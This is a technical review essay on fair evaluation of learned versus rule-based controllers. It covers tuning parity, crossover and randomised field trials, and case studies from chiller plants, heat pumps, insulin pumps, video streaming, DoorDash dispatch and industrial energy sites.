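Equal tuning on one objective also leaves open whether that objective was the right one. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, proposes eleven criteria for testing any finished controller, whether PID, MPC or machine learning. Six describe how well it follows its target, three describe how hard it works the equipment, and two describe how much error it tolerates in the model. One of the equipment measures adds up all the movement in the control signal *u*:

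$$\int_0^{T} \left|\frac{du(t)}{dt}\right| dt$$

Two chiller controllers could hold the same water temperature while one moves its valves ten times as much and wears them out sooner. Another criterion, the delay margin, is the longest extra delay the system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. An engineer can measure it without knowing how the controller works, by adding delay until the controller fails. Sarhadi accepts that nobody can optimise a controller for every criterion, and asks for systematic tests after the design is finished. Such tests would also show whether extra tuning improved a controller generally or only raised the score it was tuned on.

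### The buyer's objection

A building owner might object that equal tuning tests which control method is better, while the owner only has to decide whether to replace an untuned incumbent. On this view, spending weeks tuning the old rules means comparing the learned controller with one the building doesn't use.

The objection holds if nobody will ever retune the incumbent, but a plant can usually buy retuning too, often cheaply. Suppose that in the plant where a 10% saving is worth 40,000 euros a year, the learned controller costs 60,000 euros to install, while retuning the rules costs 5,000 and saves 7%.

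| Option | Yearly saving | Net gain over 4 years | Net gain over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 40,000 | 100,000 | 340,000 |
| Retuned rules | 28,000 | 107,000 | 275,000 |

The learned controller pays for itself in 18 months when compared only with the neglected incumbent, but it takes almost five years to recover the extra 55,000 euros it costs over retuning the rules. The ten-year figures also assume that neither option deteriorates, which is optimistic if nobody maintains the rules or if the learned controller's plant changes.

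If the objection is right that a comparison should use the incumbent the site actually has, the comparison should also use the learned controller the vendor would actually install there. A demonstration in which specialists spent three months tuning the software for one building doesn't represent a standard installation that takes two days. An owner can ask for results from the standard installation, or for the difference in results between standard and specially tuned settings, which the sensitivity measure of Adkins and colleagues captures.

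The most useful trial would include three controllers: the incumbent as found, the incumbent after a stated amount of retuning, and the learned controller. With only the last two, as in the chiller trials of Luo and colleagues, an owner can't tell how much retuning contributed.

### What a tuning statement should contain

A short statement about tuning would let readers judge how equal a comparison was. Card and colleagues found that, of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. The final settings are enough to rerun the winning controller, but they don't show how much tuning it took to find them.

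Here is an imaginary statement for a chiller plant.

| Item | Incumbent rules | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 random settings within stated ranges | 40 random settings within stated ranges |
| Computation | 2 processor-hours | 300 processor-hours |
| Expert time | 25 hours | 160 hours |
| Data | Three summers of plant records | The same three summers |
| Information available while running | Current measurements | Current measurements and a day-ahead weather forecast |
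| Stopping rule | After 40 trials, fixed in advance | After 40 trials, fixed in advance |

Both controllers had the same number of trials, but the learned controller had 150 times the computation, more than six times the expert time and a forecast that the rules lacked. If it saves 3% more energy, a reader can't tell how much of that comes from learning. A sensible next experiment would be to give the rules a simple response to the forecast, such as precooling before hot days.

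The count of trials should include failed and abandoned ones, and anything tried before the official search began. Expert time should cover the design of rewards, simulators and rules, since a good reward can take weeks of trial and error that never appear as training runs. If any trials took place on the real plant, the statement should include the violations they caused.

The stopping rule matters because a researcher who tunes a new method until it beats the baseline will nearly always succeed. If scores are evenly spread, as in the opening example, and the baseline gets one attempt, an identical method has a 91% chance of beating it within ten attempts. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the number of trials in advance or by stopping both searches by the same rule, such as after 15 trials without an improvement.

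The statement should also include the rule the evaluator used to choose the winning setting. Choosing by reward alone would have selected P3O in the Push sweep, with a safety cost above the limit. The same rule should apply to both controllers, such as choosing the setting with the lowest energy use among those that met every limit. The reported results should come from weather and loads not used in tuning.

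## Field trials that alternate or randomise the controllers

Even when both controllers are tuned fairly, a simulated comparison relies on modelled weather, equipment and users, while a field trial uses real ones. But two controllers can't run the same chiller at the same time, so a field trial compares them on different days or with different users. Most of the design work goes into making the days or users assigned to each controller as similar as possible.

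### Splitting users and switching plants

A company with thousands of users can randomly assign each of them to one of the two controllers and run both at once. Both groups then experience the same holidays, storms and outages, and with enough users, differences in things like connection quality mostly average out between the groups. If users don't know which controller they have, their expectations can't affect the result. The design works less well when one group's controller affects the other group, for example because both groups compete for the same delivery couriers.

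An owner with one plant has to alternate the controllers. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial, and online marketplaces call it a switchback. Both controllers run in the same building with the same machines and sensors, and frequent switching means they run in similar seasonal conditions. If the incumbent ran in July and the learned controller in September, the cooler weather alone would look like a saving. Alternating them daily through both months would mostly prevent this.

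Strict daily alternation also balances the weekly cycle. Because a week has an odd number of days, the controller that runs on Monday this week doesn't run on Monday next week. However, operators know which controller is coming tomorrow and might postpone awkward maintenance until the other one's turn. Tossing a coin to decide which controller goes first in each pair of days makes the schedule harder to predict and keeps the numbers of days equal. It also provides a simple test, because if the controllers were identical, the learned one would have only a 1 in 32 chance of using less energy in each of five pairs.

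Carry-over is the main problem with switching, because each controller starts with the plant in the state the other left it. Suppose both controllers would use 10,000 kWh a day if they ran alone. The learned controller lets the chilled water warm up just before the midnight handover, which saves 200 kWh, and the rule-based controller then uses an extra 200 kWh to cool it down again. The trial would record 9,800 kWh for the learned controller and 10,200 kWh for the rule-based one, a false saving of about 4%. Ignoring the first two hours after each handover removes the extra 200 kWh from the rule-based controller's total but leaves the learned controller's 200 kWh reduction, so about half of the false saving remains.

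Longer turns reduce the effect of carry-over but leave fewer turns to compare. A 90-day trial has 90 one-day turns but only about 13 one-week turns, and with one-week turns a single heatwave could fall entirely on one controller.

### Savings of 9% and 13% at two chiller plants

Luo and colleagues alternated their learned controller with the rules every day for three months at each of two sites. One plant cooled several university buildings. The other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The team dropped the two hours after each handover, sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within the same band. If $w_b$ is the share of time spent in band *b* and $s_b$ is the saving in that band, the overall saving is

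$$\hat{s} = \sum_b w_b\, s_b$$

The results were savings of about 9% at the first site and 13% at the second.

An invented example with two bands shows why this step matters.

| Band | Rules, kWh per hour | Learned, kWh per hour | Saving | Share of the rules' hours | Share of the learned controller's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 360 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Hot | 800 | 800 | 0% | 60% | 40% |

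The rules average 640 kWh an hour and the learned controller 536, so a comparison without bands gives a saving of 16%. Most of that saving arises because the learned controller happened to run in more favourable weather. If the two bands are equally common overall, the formula gives a saving of 5%.

Even 5% overstates the effect on the electricity bill. The plant uses twice as much energy in the hot hours, when the controller saves nothing, so total consumption falls by only 3.3%. The savings at the real plants may have been overstated in the same way, because the learned controller saved most in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues weight the bands by time and chart the savings in each band as percentages. If they averaged those percentages, the percentage saving in kilowatt-hours was probably below the headline figure.

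Luo and colleagues suggest that savings were smaller in hot weather because machines near full capacity leave a controller fewer choices. Both trials took place between the hot and cool seasons. The researchers expect similar results across the year because the weather varied during the trials, but a site that does most of its cooling in high summer should probably expect smaller savings.

The reported savings have no confidence intervals. Three months of alternation gives each controller about 45 days. If daily energy use still varied by 15% after adjustment for weather and load, the standard error of the saving would be about 3 percentage points, and a 9% saving would have a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 15%. Positive results at two sites make a true saving of zero less likely, but they don't establish whether to expect 5% or 15% at the next site.

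The controller also changed during the trials. The model retrained every day, and engineers made several changes to the software that carried out its commands. A hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run, and the model made the other decisions. Luo and colleagues plot the saving over time for one trial, where it grew over the months. They offer three possible reasons: more training data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. The trial can't separate their effects. All the savings are relative to the retuned rules.

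### Violations "at a comparable rate"

The learned controller's 59 action limits held by design, but for its 24 limits on later sensor readings it relied on ten neural networks that predicted the readings over the next 15 minutes. It kept an action only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, *u* is the limit and α was 1. The more the networks disagreed, the further the controller stayed from the limit.

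Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller satisfied the sensor limits most of the time, "at a comparable rate" to the rule-based controller. They support this with a chart of average satisfaction for each limit, which covers only one of the two trials. These averages don't show how large the violations were, how long they lasted, or what happened on the worst days. For example, two controllers could each satisfy a temperature limit 98% of the time over 45 days, even if one violated it for about half an hour every day and the other for almost 22 hours on a single day.

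| Controller | Violations | Total time | Largest excess | Longest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 minutes every afternoon | 22 hours | 0.5°F | 29 minutes |
| B | One breakdown | 22 hours | 6°F | 22 hours |

The clinic at the second site could probably tolerate A, but B might force it to close for a day. The worst day and the longest violation of each limit would distinguish A from B, as would CVaR. A "comparable" rate also doesn't meet the joint test for savings and safety, because nobody had set a margin for how much worse the learned controller could be.

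Dropping the hours after a handover makes sense when comparing energy use, but it could hide violations. Two hours a day is only 8% of the data, but a plant is likely to be unsettled just after a change of controller. If the analysis also counted automatic returns to the rules as handovers, it left out the two hours after each of the learned controller's serious violations that triggered a return. A trial can avoid this by excluding the handover hours only from the energy comparison and reporting their violations separately.

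During the trials, Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, which supplied the building management system, to loosen some of the limits. A few were so tight that both controllers broke them. Others conflicted and left the learned controller with no permitted action, or forbade actions that the rule-based controller regularly took. The changes were reasonable because the facility managers had never had to write such limits down before. But the team found many of the problems by studying what restricted the learned controller, so the corrections were likely to favour it. Scoring both controllers against both the original and final limits would show how much the changes mattered.

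Records of whether a controller kept within a limit are also only as reliable as the sensor used. At one plant, the supply water had a ceiling of 45°F on the main sensor, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main one. The learned controller found that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the ceiling on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as a successful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which is right if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F and the violation went unrecorded. A controller that relied on the chiller's sensor would have set the chiller to 45°F, leaving an unintended 2°F margin on the main sensor. Checking the sensors before and after a trial takes little effort compared with running the trial.

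### A house where the incumbent ran two winters earlier

In their heat pump study, Mulayim and colleagues alternated only one of the new controllers with the incumbent. In the winter of 2022–23, they interleaved days of MPC with days on the ordinary thermostat schedule. They ran RL in the same house in January and February 2025, with no incumbent days in between.

| | Incumbent | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
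| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | | 18% (4 to 31) | 21% (3 to 38) |
| Saving, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference (95% interval) | | 11% (7 to 15) | 8% (4 to 12) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied, average | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied, highest | 22% | 25% | 29% |

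RL's saving falls from 21% to 8% when the calculation excludes the savings from keeping the house cooler. RL then saves slightly less than MPC instead of slightly more, although neither difference is statistically significant. RL's average predicted dissatisfaction exceeded the 10% that practitioners usually accept, and the occupants reported discomfort three times during RL's month.

Adjusting for temperature can't correct for everything that may have changed in two years, such as the occupants' habits or the condition of the heat pump. A few weeks of incumbent days in early 2025 would have helped correct for these changes. The first comparison is also imprecise because it has only 23 days of RL. Its data are compatible with both a saving of 3% and one of 38%.

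The analysis excludes days with communication problems and days on which a controller ran for less than 20 hours. This gives a cleaner estimate of how the algorithm performs when it works, but an owner is also affected by the days when the connection fails. The results should therefore report the number of excluded days and the temperatures on them.

### Insulin pumps that take turns

The potential harm is more serious in crossover trials of automated insulin pumps, whose controllers read a patient's blood sugar and set the insulin dose. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, describes a pilot trial that compared a neural-network controller with an established MPC controller in random order. The results cover both performance and the main danger. Blood sugar was in the target range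 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with MPC. It was below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, 1.9% and 1.8% of the time, or about 27 and 26 minutes a day. The network needed a sixth of the computation that MPC did.

However, trials this small provide little evidence about the danger. Another review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes a trial by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults spent one week with their usual commercial system and one week with a neural-network controller. With the network, they spent an average of 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If that standard deviation measures variation between patients, the 95% interval for the average runs from zero to about 3.5%, or 50 minutes a day. Six people are also very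 unlikely to experience, in one week, the rare severe episodes that worry doctors most.

### Five ways to stream television

Online services can run much larger trials. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes Puffer, a free website that streams live television and randomly assigns each visit to one of several controllers. Viewers don't know which one they have.

The server cuts each programme into two-second chunks and stores each in ten versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. The controller chooses which version of the next chunk to send. The viewer's browser buffers up to 15 seconds of video. If chunks arrive more slowly than they play, the buffer eventually empties and the picture freezes, which is called a stall. Sending sharper versions therefore increases the risk of a stall. Stalls annoy viewers but damage nothing, so Puffer is better evidence on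 how to measure rare failures than on how to prevent physical harm.

The main trial compared five controllers:

- Buffer control, a simple rule, allows larger chunks when the buffer is fuller.
- MPC estimates the connection's speed from the last five chunks and plans the next five.
- RobustMPC is a more cautious version of MPC.
- Pensieve is a neural network, trained by RL in simulation, that chooses the version directly.
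- Fugu plans like MPC, but a neural network trained on Puffer's own traffic predicts how long each chunk will take to arrive.

The results cover 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing between January and October 2019. Picture quality measures, in decibels, how closely the compressed picture matches the original. The second column shows the share of time stalled, converted to seconds per hour.

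| Controller | Time stalled | Stalled seconds per hour | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 4.7 | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 7.9 | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| Buffer control | 0.19% | 6.8 | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 6.1 | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 4.3 | 16.01 | 0.98 |

Fugu had better picture quality and fewer stalls than every other controller except RobustMPC, which stalled slightly less but had the worst picture quality. Among the four controllers other than Fugu, those with fewer stalls had worse picture quality, so none beat another on both measures. Yan and colleagues conclude that neither RL nor the classical planning methods outperformed the simple buffer rule.

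That conclusion depends on leaving out the last column, where buffer control did worst. Fugu and both MPC controllers choose chunks to maximise a composite score, which subtracts one point for each decibel of change in quality and 100 points for each second of stalling. Applying those weights to the averages in the table gives roughly 15.6 for Fugu, 15.4 for MPC, 15.1 for buffer control, 14.9 for Pensieve and 14.8 for RobustMPC. MPC beats buffer control on this score, but Pensieve and RobustMPC still don't.

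The 2019 draft of *Learning in situ* had 458,801 streams and slightly different figures, such as 0.12% stalling and 16.9 dB for Fugu. The controllers ranked in the same order, but people assigned to Fugu watched 10–20% longer than the others in the draft and only 5–9% longer in the final version. Between the two versions, Yan and colleagues added data and corrected errors in their analysis software. The extra viewing came entirely from the longest few percent of visits, and they say they don't fully understand it.

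### Why a year of viewing could miss a 20% improvement

Only 4% of streams had any stall. Viewers lost an average of about one second per stream across all streams, but nearly half a minute in streams that stalled. Slow connections accounted for 14% of viewing time and 83% of stalls, so an hour on a slow connection had about 30 times as many stalls as an hour on a faster one. The distribution of stall time is heavy-tailed, which means the average depends mostly on a small number of bad cases and changes noticeably if one controller happens to get a few more of them.

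Even with about 2.6 years of viewing per controller, the 95% intervals for time stalled were between ±13% and ±21% of the average. Fugu stalled for about 32% less time than buffer control, a difference large enough to detect at that precision, but Pensieve's 11% reduction was too small. Yan and colleagues calculate that with one year of viewing per controller, even a 20% improvement would be statistically undetectable. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of 3% to 25%, based on recorded network speeds or real tests lasting hours or days.

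Puffer collects a year of viewing data in about six days because around 60 people are watching at any time, while a single chiller plant takes a year to produce a year of data. If the plant's failures were as unevenly distributed as Puffer's video stalls, a three-month trial would be unlikely to detect even a large change in their frequency.

The published intervals may be somewhat too narrow. Puffer assigns whole visits to a controller, and one visit can include many streams as the viewer changes channels. Yan and colleagues calculated the intervals for stalling by resampling individual streams. The trial had about 12 streams for every internet address, and streams over the same poor connection are likely to stall together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent streams.

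Unlike buildings, viewers can also leave a trial. Someone who gives up after a long stall contributes no further stalls, so a controller that drives away people with slow connections would look better for the rest of the trial. Reporting how many people left soon after a stall would help detect this.

A far larger trial had the same difficulty with stalls. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, compared an RL-based controller with Facebook's existing rules over one week and more than 30 million viewing sessions. The average bitrate, the amount of data sent per second of video, rose by 1.6%, and the increase was statistically clear every day. Stalls fell by 0.4%, which Yan and colleagues regard as within the noise, so even this trial was too small to confirm a gain in reliability of that size.

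### The simulator's winner on real connections

Yan and colleagues also tested the controllers on an emulated network that replayed recorded broadband speeds. On that network, Pensieve had the fewest stalls and MPC had the best picture quality. With real viewers, RobustMPC and Fugu stalled less than Pensieve, and Fugu had slightly better picture quality than MPC. A version of Fugu trained on the emulated network performed worse with real viewers than every other controller in that comparison.

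One possible explanation is that Pensieve had been trained on unrepresentative recordings. In January 2020, the team retrained it on connection speeds recorded from Puffer's viewers and ran another randomised comparison for a month, with 244,028 streams. The new Pensieve performed better than the old one but still significantly worse than buffer control and Fugu. A recording can't reproduce everything about a connection, partly because a real connection's speed depends on the size of the chunk being sent.

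The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Pensieve, which was designed to maximise bitrate, while the trial scored picture quality. The other four controllers were also given the picture quality of every available version of the video in advance. Yan and colleagues did ask Pensieve's developers for advice, and they trained six Pensieve models and chose the best after trying them on a few real networks. They accept that Pensieve might do better with the same information.

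Fugu was retrained daily, but in a comparison over 490,596 streams, the current version did no better than versions several months old. This may not hold for a chiller plant, where equipment wears and seasons change. An owner could test a frozen version alongside the one that keeps learning, to see whether daily retraining improves performance enough to justify a less informative safety record.

### Switching 4,000 regions every two hours

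A 2026 trial at the food-delivery company DoorDash combined random assignment with switching. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, Wu, Hou and Xie (2026) kept the existing software for assigning orders to couriers, which weighs fast delivery against efficiency. The incumbent used one fixed weight, while the learned controller could raise or lower the weight by up to 20% for each store, about every 20 seconds. A lower weight encourages batching, in which one courier carries several orders.

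For two weeks, the trial randomly assigned each of about 4,000 regions the learned or the fixed weight every two hours. This gave about 670,000 turns, compared with 90 in a three-month chiller trial that switched daily.

| Measure | Fixed weight | Estimated change with the learned controller | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier time per delivery | 1,163 s | −1.3 s | 0.019 |
| Courier waiting time | 277 s | −0.9 s | 0.004 |
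| Orders batched | 47.5% | +0.5 points | < 0.001 |
| Delivery time for the customer | 1,956 s | +1.0 s | 0.26 |
| Orders more than 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.01 points | 0.24 |

The gain is tiny, at about 0.1% of courier time, but may be worth having at DoorDash's scale. Wu, Hou and Xie conclude that delivery quality did not get worse, because neither of the last two changes is statistically significant. That would be a poor argument in a small trial, but here the data are good enough to put a tight limit on any harm. Calculated from the *p*-values, the one-sided 95% upper bounds are about 2.4 extra seconds per delivery and 0.005 percentage points more late orders, or one extra late order in 20,000. If the company had set a margin of five seconds in advance, the controller would have met it comfortably.

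The result relies on a statistical adjustment that uses data from before the trial to reduce noise. Without the adjustment, average delivery times differed by 4 seconds instead of 1. The paper also reports a small improvement in lateness for the dinner period (*p* = 0.040), but this is one of ten comparisons in the results, so it could easily be chance.

Carry-over is harder to rule out, although Wu, Hou and Xie monitored it during the trial. An average delivery takes 33 minutes, so more than a quarter of the orders placed in a two-hour turn finish after it ends, and half the time the other controller is running by then. Couriers may also move between neighbouring regions with different controllers. Both effects would tend to make the controllers look more alike than they are, which would understate the savings and any harm. A learned controller could therefore pass a safety test partly because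 its problems had also worsened the incumbent's results.

DoorDash could also limit how much of its operation was exposed to experiments. To collect training data, it tried random weights in only 0.5% of regions at a time, or about 20 regions, for roughly two days. It then spent another two days mixing random weights with the choices of a first trained version. The owner of one chiller plant would have to expose the whole building to each experiment.

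## Reports from single industrial sites

Few companies can split 4,000 regions between two controllers. A factory usually has one heating network, and a trial there often means running the learned controller for a few days or weeks and writing up what happened, as doctors do in a case report.

A trial at one site can prove that a learned controller is able to run real equipment. If an RL controller runs a boiler house for three days, its data connections work and it responds fast enough. A trial can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. It is much weaker evidence about savings, because a drop in energy use since last year may be due to milder weather.

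A concurrent comparison avoids this problem. *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control* (Langner, Kovačević and colleagues) compared heating controllers in three identical buildings, but few factories have an identical plant to compare against. Operators of high-risk sites are also reluctant to experiment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that safe RL is rarely used in real environments, and then mostly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Many industrial studies therefore use a simulator for at least one side of the comparison, which readers of a headline figure can easily miss.

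### Three days on a Darmstadt heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses an RL controller that ran the hot-water network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power (CHP) units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes heat only. One tank stores hot water, and a second, the buffer, sits between the heat producers and the consumers. The target temperature is 70°C during production and 55°C when the network only heats the building.

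Every three minutes, the RL controller chooses one of three options for each CHP unit, the boiler and the storage tank, which gives 81 combinations. Local controls still operate the pumps and valves. During production, the rule-based incumbent takes over when the temperature in the middle of the buffer leaves the range from 45 to 85°C, and RL resumes once it returns to that range.

The comparison uses five measures. The simulation covered 90 days and the site experiments three days for each controller.

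| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, on site | RL, on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Security of supply: shortfall below the target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Wear: average CHP running time (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

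The controller operated stably on site, but most of its advantage disappeared. It cut costs by 18% in simulation, but on site it cost about 4% more than the rules, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. Only emissions were still better than with the rules, by 1.4%.

Part of this reversal came from the incumbent rules, whose efficiency rose from 69.7% to 74.7%, while RL's was almost the same in both settings. The simulator may have underestimated the rules' efficiency, or the three days may have suited them better than the 90 simulated days. Simulating the same three days would help distinguish between these explanations.

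Lademann and colleagues describe RL as less promising on site for the first four measures, but its result for wear improved. Its average CHP running time rose from 4.4 to 10.8 hours, almost level with the rules. This is weak evidence, because a CHP unit can complete fewer than seven runs of that length in three days. Running time also doesn't capture wear from how the storage tank was operated. The RL controller kept the tank active all the time and frequently switched it between charging and discharging.

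The comparison is stronger than in most case reports because the researchers controlled the heat demand and the weather hardly affects this network, but they couldn't give both controllers the same starting temperatures. If three days of demand came to 5,000 kWh and one controller started with an extra 100 kWh of stored heat, it would need to produce 2% less heat, which is half the size of the cost difference. The cost result could easily reverse in another run. The difference between temperature shortfalls of 3.5°C and 1.1°C is harder to explain this way, although each controller was run only once.

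### A small model error and a large gap

The Darmstadt simulator was fairly accurate by the usual test. An early version, which Lademann, Clement and colleagues describe in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6% over 24 hours. The version used for the RL results had errors of 6% and 5% over two days. These errors are much smaller than the 18% cost saving the simulator predicted, but the saving did not appear on site.

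One possible reason is that a simulator can be accurate for one controller but not for another. The early validation used the rule-based controller both on site and in the model, so it tested only the conditions that the rules create. RL used the storage tank very differently. Each tank has only three temperature sensors, and the water inside forms layers, so even the real tank's state of charge is uncertain. Engineers could check the simulator's accuracy for the learned controller by running that controller's schedule on site for a day and measuring the simulator's error.

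A better simulator would not have fixed every problem, because even in simulation the controller left the second CHP unit off and didn't use the storage tank to take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to missing forecasts, the reward's weights and delays, and a discount factor that gave too little weight to later rewards.

The team also published its experimental records in *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026). The files include monitoring data at one-minute intervals and experiments with MPC and a market-based controller. Records at this resolution can show how long each temperature shortfall lasted, which a single summary figure cannot.

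### An office whose other controllers ran in a model

In *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2025), an RL controller controlled the heating in a real office of 23 square metres in Dübendorf, Switzerland, for two weeks. It adjusted the valve that supplies hot water to pipes in the concrete ceiling. The controller first learned to imitate 15 days of decisions by a rule-based controller, then continued to learn in the office.

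Silvestri and colleagues compared the reinforcement learning (RL) controller with controllers that ran only in a digital twin, a detailed simulation calibrated to the office. They replayed RL's recorded valve positions in the same twin so that model errors would affect every controller. The table shows results relative to RL's, which are set to 100. Temperature violations measure how far the temperature was outside 21–23°C during occupied hours, added up over time.

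| Controller | Energy | Temperature violations |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 100 | 100 |
| Rules, heating between 21 and 23°C | 169 | 175 |
| Rules, heating between 21 and 22°C | 161 | 115 |
| PI control, setpoint 22°C | 145 | 42 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) dominates both rule sets but not proportional-integral (PI) control, which had 58% less violation than RL and used more energy.

It is unclear how much more PI used than RL. The paper gives the figure as 45%, which would make PI more efficient than either rule set, but it also calls PI the least efficient controller. The two statements could be consistent if RL used 45% less than PI, which would put PI at about 182 in the table.

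Silvestri and colleagues explain PI's energy use by saying that it cannot handle several objectives at once. A simpler explanation is that PI aimed for 22°C while RL learned to stay near the lower limit of 21°C. Lowering PI's setpoint to 21.5°C would probably have saved energy but caused some extra violations, and PI had room for more. RL also used a six-hour forecast of the outdoor temperature and information about occupancy, which PI did not.

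RL used 37.4 kWh in the twin and 37.9 kWh in the real office, so model error is unlikely to explain its 41% saving over the first rule set. It is less certain that RL had 13% fewer violations than the second rule set, because the twin's temperature was typically off by about half a degree and that rule set worked within a band of only one degree.

The absolute saving was also tiny. The first rule set would have used about 63 kWh over the two weeks, so RL saved about 26 kWh, worth roughly five euros at 20 cents per kWh. Silvestri and colleagues estimate that installing suitable monitoring and control equipment in a building without it would cost 5,000 to 20,000 euros per heating zone.

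They credit the improvement over the rules largely to continued learning in the office. But judging by its settings, the controller probably updated its policy only once every 576 five-minute steps, or about seven times in two weeks. Running a frozen copy of the initial policy in the twin would show how much those updates contributed.

The most useful finding for other engineers may be that, between the sixth and seventh days, the controller left the heating off during occupied hours when the office was below 21°C. It had apparently predicted that heat from the occupants would warm the room. The fallback covered malfunctions and lost connections, but not bad decisions by a working controller. Two weeks is too short to estimate how often this failure would happen, but one occurrence is enough to justify a rule that turns on the heating whenever an occupied room is too cold.

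An earlier trial in the same office tested simulated savings more directly. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, trained a different RL controller for cooling. In simulation, it used 15–50% less energy than three rule sets and had 25% fewer temperature violations. Over a two-month cooling season in the real office, it improved temperature control by 68% relative to the best rule set but saved no energy. The controller was still worth having, but for its temperature control rather than the energy savings that the simulation had emphasised.

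### One simulated day of compressed air

Factories use compressed air to power tools, and higher pressure takes more electricity to maintain. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL controller for three 30-kilowatt compressors at a tool manufacturer. The RL controller used about 4% less energy than the installed controller by keeping the average pressure lower.

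The 4% comes from a simulation of one representative day, using air demand recorded in the factory. The RL controller never ran there. Bezold and colleagues say that evaluating performance over several days was beyond the scope of a paper mainly about explaining the controller's decisions.

A saving this small is sensitive to model error. If the installed controller's energy use came from the factory's meters and the RL controller's came from the model, a model that underestimated power by 4% would create the whole saving. The Darmstadt simulator's errors were larger than 4% even after calibration. Running both controllers in the same model would reduce this risk, but the installed controller's logic is proprietary.

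The forecasts may also have helped the controller. In the simulated setups, it received between one and five future demand values, covering the next 5 to 25 seconds. If these values came from the recording, they matched the actual demand exactly, while in a factory they would have to be predicted.

The safety result covers only one direction. On the test day, the pressure stayed below the technical limit of 8 bar. The reward's pressure penalty is

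$$P_{\text{pressure}} = \alpha \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)$$

where *p* is the pressure, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference pressure and α is a weight. The penalty is zero whenever the pressure is below the reference. But tools need a minimum pressure, and a controller that saves energy by lowering the pressure is more likely to break the lower limit than the upper one. A fair comparison would therefore include the time each controller spent below the minimum pressure and how far it fell.

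Bezold and colleagues tested the policy's responses to artificial inputs. At lower pressures, it generally ran the compressors harder as forecast demand rose, and pressure influenced its decisions more than any other input. These tests are a good way to catch an obviously broken policy, but they don't measure its violation rate.

### Offshore gas: better tracking and more overheating

The offshore study is the furthest from a real site. In *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*, Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform that compresses natural gas for export and carbon dioxide for injection underground. They call their model a simplified digital twin. An RL controller makes small adjustments to a flow target and four pressure setpoints. PI loops keep running beneath it, as does the existing protection against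 surge, a damaging reversal of flow in a compressor.

The test was a sudden increase of 20 kg per second in gas production. RL cut the total tracking error by about 54% compared with PI loops with fixed setpoints. An MPC controller tracked almost equally well. RL used slightly more power than PI and about 7% more than MPC.

RL also violated the temperature limits more than either of the others. It had 80–90% more violations than MPC, and their total size was about 40% greater, so the average violation was about a quarter smaller. Most of the violations came from strong early corrections, especially in the third stage of carbon dioxide compression.

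The reward penalized high temperatures, but the controller could still trade higher temperatures for better tracking. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that a real platform would need additional safety mechanisms, such as hard limits or a filter that blocks unsafe actions. These mechanisms could also change the tracking result, because some of the improvement may depend on the corrections that caused the overheating.

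The training setup may have contributed to the violations. Training episodes lasted 300 seconds, but the production increase came 400 seconds into the test. Unless the training included other disturbances, the controller had not been trained on anything like it. All the training used a single seed, so a controller trained with a different seed might have violated the limits more or less often.

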